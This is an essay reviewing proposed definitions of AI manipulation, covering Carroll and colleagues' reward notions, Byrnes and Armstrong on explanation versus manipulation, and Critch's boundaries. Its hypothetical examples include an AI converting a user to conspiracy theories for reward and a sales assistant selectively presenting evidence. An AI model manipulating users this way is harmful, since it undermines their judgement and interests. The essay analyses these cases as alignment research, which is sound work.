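In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values each round in which the AI does nothing at 10 and each round of conspiracy theories at −100. Once he sees the theories, he becomes a believer and values further rounds of them at 100 and rounds in which the AI does nothing at −100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

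One notion of alignment, real-time reward, lets Bob judge each round as he is when it begins.

| Number of rounds | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more rounds, the AI does best by converting Bob, because his approval once converted outweighs his initial objection. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period work much like this, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

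ParetoUD is a much more cautious notion. It lets the AI follow a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function that the person might come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. Over three rounds, the conspiracy theories score −300 under Bob's natural reward function and doing nothing scores 30, so the AI leaves him alone.

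Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. Optimizing real-time reward gets her exercising, while ParetoUD leaves her on the couch. Someone who wants the AI to leave Bob alone but encourage Diana can't get both results from a rule based only on the mathematics, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

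The six other notions they compare also have problems.

| Notion | How it judges the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By what the person wants at the start | It can lock in wants she would have outgrown |
| Final reward | By what she wants at the end | The AI can change her until she approves |
| Natural shifts | By what she would have come to want without the AI | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
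| Constrained real-time reward | By what she wants at each moment, but the AI mustn't alter how her wants develop | Often the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | By what she wants now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait can still pay off in one step |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |

All eight either permit influence that the person may not want or are so cautious that they often leave the AI with nothing to do.

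Suppose a user has Armstrong and Mindermann's "twisted" reward function. She values the monthly plan at 1 and the annual plan at 0.2 until she reads the annual-plan message, which swaps the two values. ParetoUD forbids the message because she would then buy the annual plan, which her earlier reward function values at only 0.2. Under real-time reward, if she judges the purchase after reading the message, the plan she buys is worth 1 to her whether or not the assistant sends it. The assistant would therefore have a reason to send the message if doing so left her even slightly more enthusiastic.

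Inferring these reward functions still requires a model of human behaviour. Carroll and colleagues define them as whatever the best available inference method would produce for a person in each cognitive state. They note that such methods generally assume Boltzmann rationality, under which a habit of following the crowd counts as a preference, and say that removing the habit first would require a normative stance. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

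### Aiming at understanding

We could judge the AI by its aim instead. Byrnes considers a rule that the AI must give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. An assistant that picks the annual-plan message to increase sales would break this rule, but a comparison website that lists every plan's popularity could publish the same sentence without breaking it. Applying the rule doesn't require a model of the user, and the result fits the common view that a salesperson's advice deserves more suspicion than a neutral guide's.

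Byrnes rejects the rule because he wants advanced AI to explain surprising and important truths to people. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and plans how to help, so the teacher is trying to influence what the student will believe. Since beliefs affect desires, the teacher can't be indifferent to the student's desires either. Byrnes expects an AI with no interest in whether people understood it to be useless as a teacher.

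One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but not for them to reach any particular conclusion. The shopping assistant would make sure that a user knew the price, the eight-month break-even point and what "customers like you" means, then stop, even if she was about to choose the more expensive plan. That works for facts she can repeat back. But if understanding the message includes giving it the right weight, she should end up 64% confident, and Bayes' rule is again the reference process. Another commenter pointed out that a conspiracy theorist may also sincerely want you to understand.

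Armstrong argues that no boundary separates manipulation from explanation. An AI with the best intentions would simplify, leave things out, and emphasise whatever helped you follow its point, and so would a clever manipulator. Requiring the AI to be truthful doesn't help, because it could manipulate you with the whole truth just by choosing the order of the facts. The only difference he can find is whether you understand the situation better at the end. But rewarding an AI for improving your understanding means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which was the original worry. He still thinks developers could ban the most extreme practices.

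A commenter replied that Armstrong had shown only that some simple definitions fail, and that it would be hard to prove that no definition exists. That seems right, since Armstrong's argument here isn't a theorem like the one about preferences. The commenter also gave an example in which better information leads someone to a worse choice, which makes a definition harder to find.

Suppose a user expects a monthly subscription to be worth 1 to her and an annual one 2, when they are really worth 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but still picks the annual plan, which is the better one. The assistant then shows her plenty of accurate evidence about the annual plan and none about the monthly plan. She learns that the annual plan is worth 2/3, so she switches to the monthly plan, which she still believes is worth 1. Although she knows more than before, she is 1/6 worse off with each purchase.

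The commenter would call this manipulation if the assistant did it on purpose. The user follows Bayes' rule throughout, so a definition based on irrationality would miss it, and so would a test of whether her beliefs had become more accurate. Measuring her regret would catch it, but that requires specifying what she wants.

The example assumes that she never asks why the assistant is telling her about only one plan. A Bayesian who knew that the assistant was selecting the evidence would allow for that. Her mistake would also fade if she kept buying. If the spread in value between single purchases is about as large as her initial uncertainty, three typical months on the monthly plan would lower her estimate to 0.625, and she would switch back.

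### Incentives, intent and covertness

Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on manipulation by AI describes four features that a definition could use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An AI has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. We can find an incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the AI's action to its reward that passes through the user's mind. If the company trained the assistant to sell annual plans, the path runs from the message to how users see the plan, then to their purchase and the assistant's reward.

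An AI may have an incentive without having learned to act on it, so a definition might also require intent. Intent here means something like planning how an action will serve an objective, without implying that the AI has a mind. One sign of intent would be that the assistant changes its behaviour when its words have different effects. If it learned that some users avoid whatever is popular, and stopped showing them the message while still showing it to everyone else, it would seem to be choosing the message for its effect on sales.

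Defining manipulation as having an incentive to change people's beliefs and planning how to do so doesn't require a model of good reasoning, but the definition is too broad. A program that chooses mathematics exercises to help students learn has such an incentive and may plan how to change their beliefs, possibly at a student's request.

Covertness, the degree to which someone is unaware of how an AI is trying to change her, could distinguish these cases. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she meaningfully agrees to it and coercion when she doesn't. They admit it is unclear what she has to be unaware of. It could be how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is there at all.

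The user can see the annual-plan message, but she may not know that the company trained the assistant to sell annual plans. She may also not notice that the word "most" persuaded her. If the company only has to disclose the training, the message would no longer count as manipulation once it included "we trained this assistant to sell annual plans", even if 73% of users still chose the plan. If she has to notice her own mental response, much influence is covert, including a friend's advice that she accepts without thinking. We would then need a human model to determine which unnoticed responses are a problem. Asking users whether they noticed may not help, because they can be mistaken and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

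Defining harm requires a baseline, and "what would have happened without the AI" is ambiguous. For a social media feed, it could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarised without the system, and it isn't obvious that an AI should preserve that outcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. They accept that this still involves value judgements, since it may be wrong to honour some of people's stated wishes.

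### Crossing a person's boundary

In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, the world normally affects a person through a boundary made up of her skin and senses. For example, light reaches her eyes, which send signals to her brain. The post defines a boundary violation as an influence that gets inside her without going through this boundary.

The idea comes from Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, who divides the world into a living system's inner parts (V), its actions (A), its perceptions (P) and its environment (E). The amount of outside influence that bypasses perception, which he calls infiltration, is

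I(V and A at the next moment; E now, given V, A and P now)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. Suppose we already know everything about a user's inner state, actions and perceptions. If knowing about her surroundings as well would help us predict what she does next, then something is reaching her by another route.

This could explain why the thirst hormone in Douglas's prison seems different from food at eye level, because the food works through the prisoners' eyes and the hormone through their blood. But the prisoners inhale the hormone, so it bypasses the boundary only if we don't count the lining of the lungs as part of the boundary.

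The annual-plan message enters through a user's eyes, so its infiltration is zero. The same is true of lies, threats and hypnotic videos. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* wrote that it "doesn't help very much" to know that an attacker can hijack you only through the expected channels. To define manipulation, the proposal needs a second condition, such as whether the person deliberately accepts the influence.

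Critch's account contains a similar idea. He describes a living system by a decision rule that determines what the system does next from its inner state, actions and perceptions. Something can cross the system's boundary without violating it if the crossing follows that rule. For example, two single-celled organisms can each open their membranes to exchange DNA.

However, Critch requires the rule only to predict what the system does, not to be a good way of deciding. If a user takes the annual plan whenever she reads the word "most", an accurate decision rule will include that habit, so the message will respect her rule, as will anything else she reads or hears. To call the message a violation, we would have to leave the habit out of her rule on the normative assumption that it isn't really a way of deciding.

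The decision rule also has to keep describing her over time, so an influence that permanently changed how she makes decisions could count as a violation even if nobody had judged her old way of deciding to be rational. Brainwashing might count, but so could a good course in probability. We could allow for the course by including in the rule how she learns from what she hears, but a rule that predicts everything she might learn would also predict how she responds to brainwashing.
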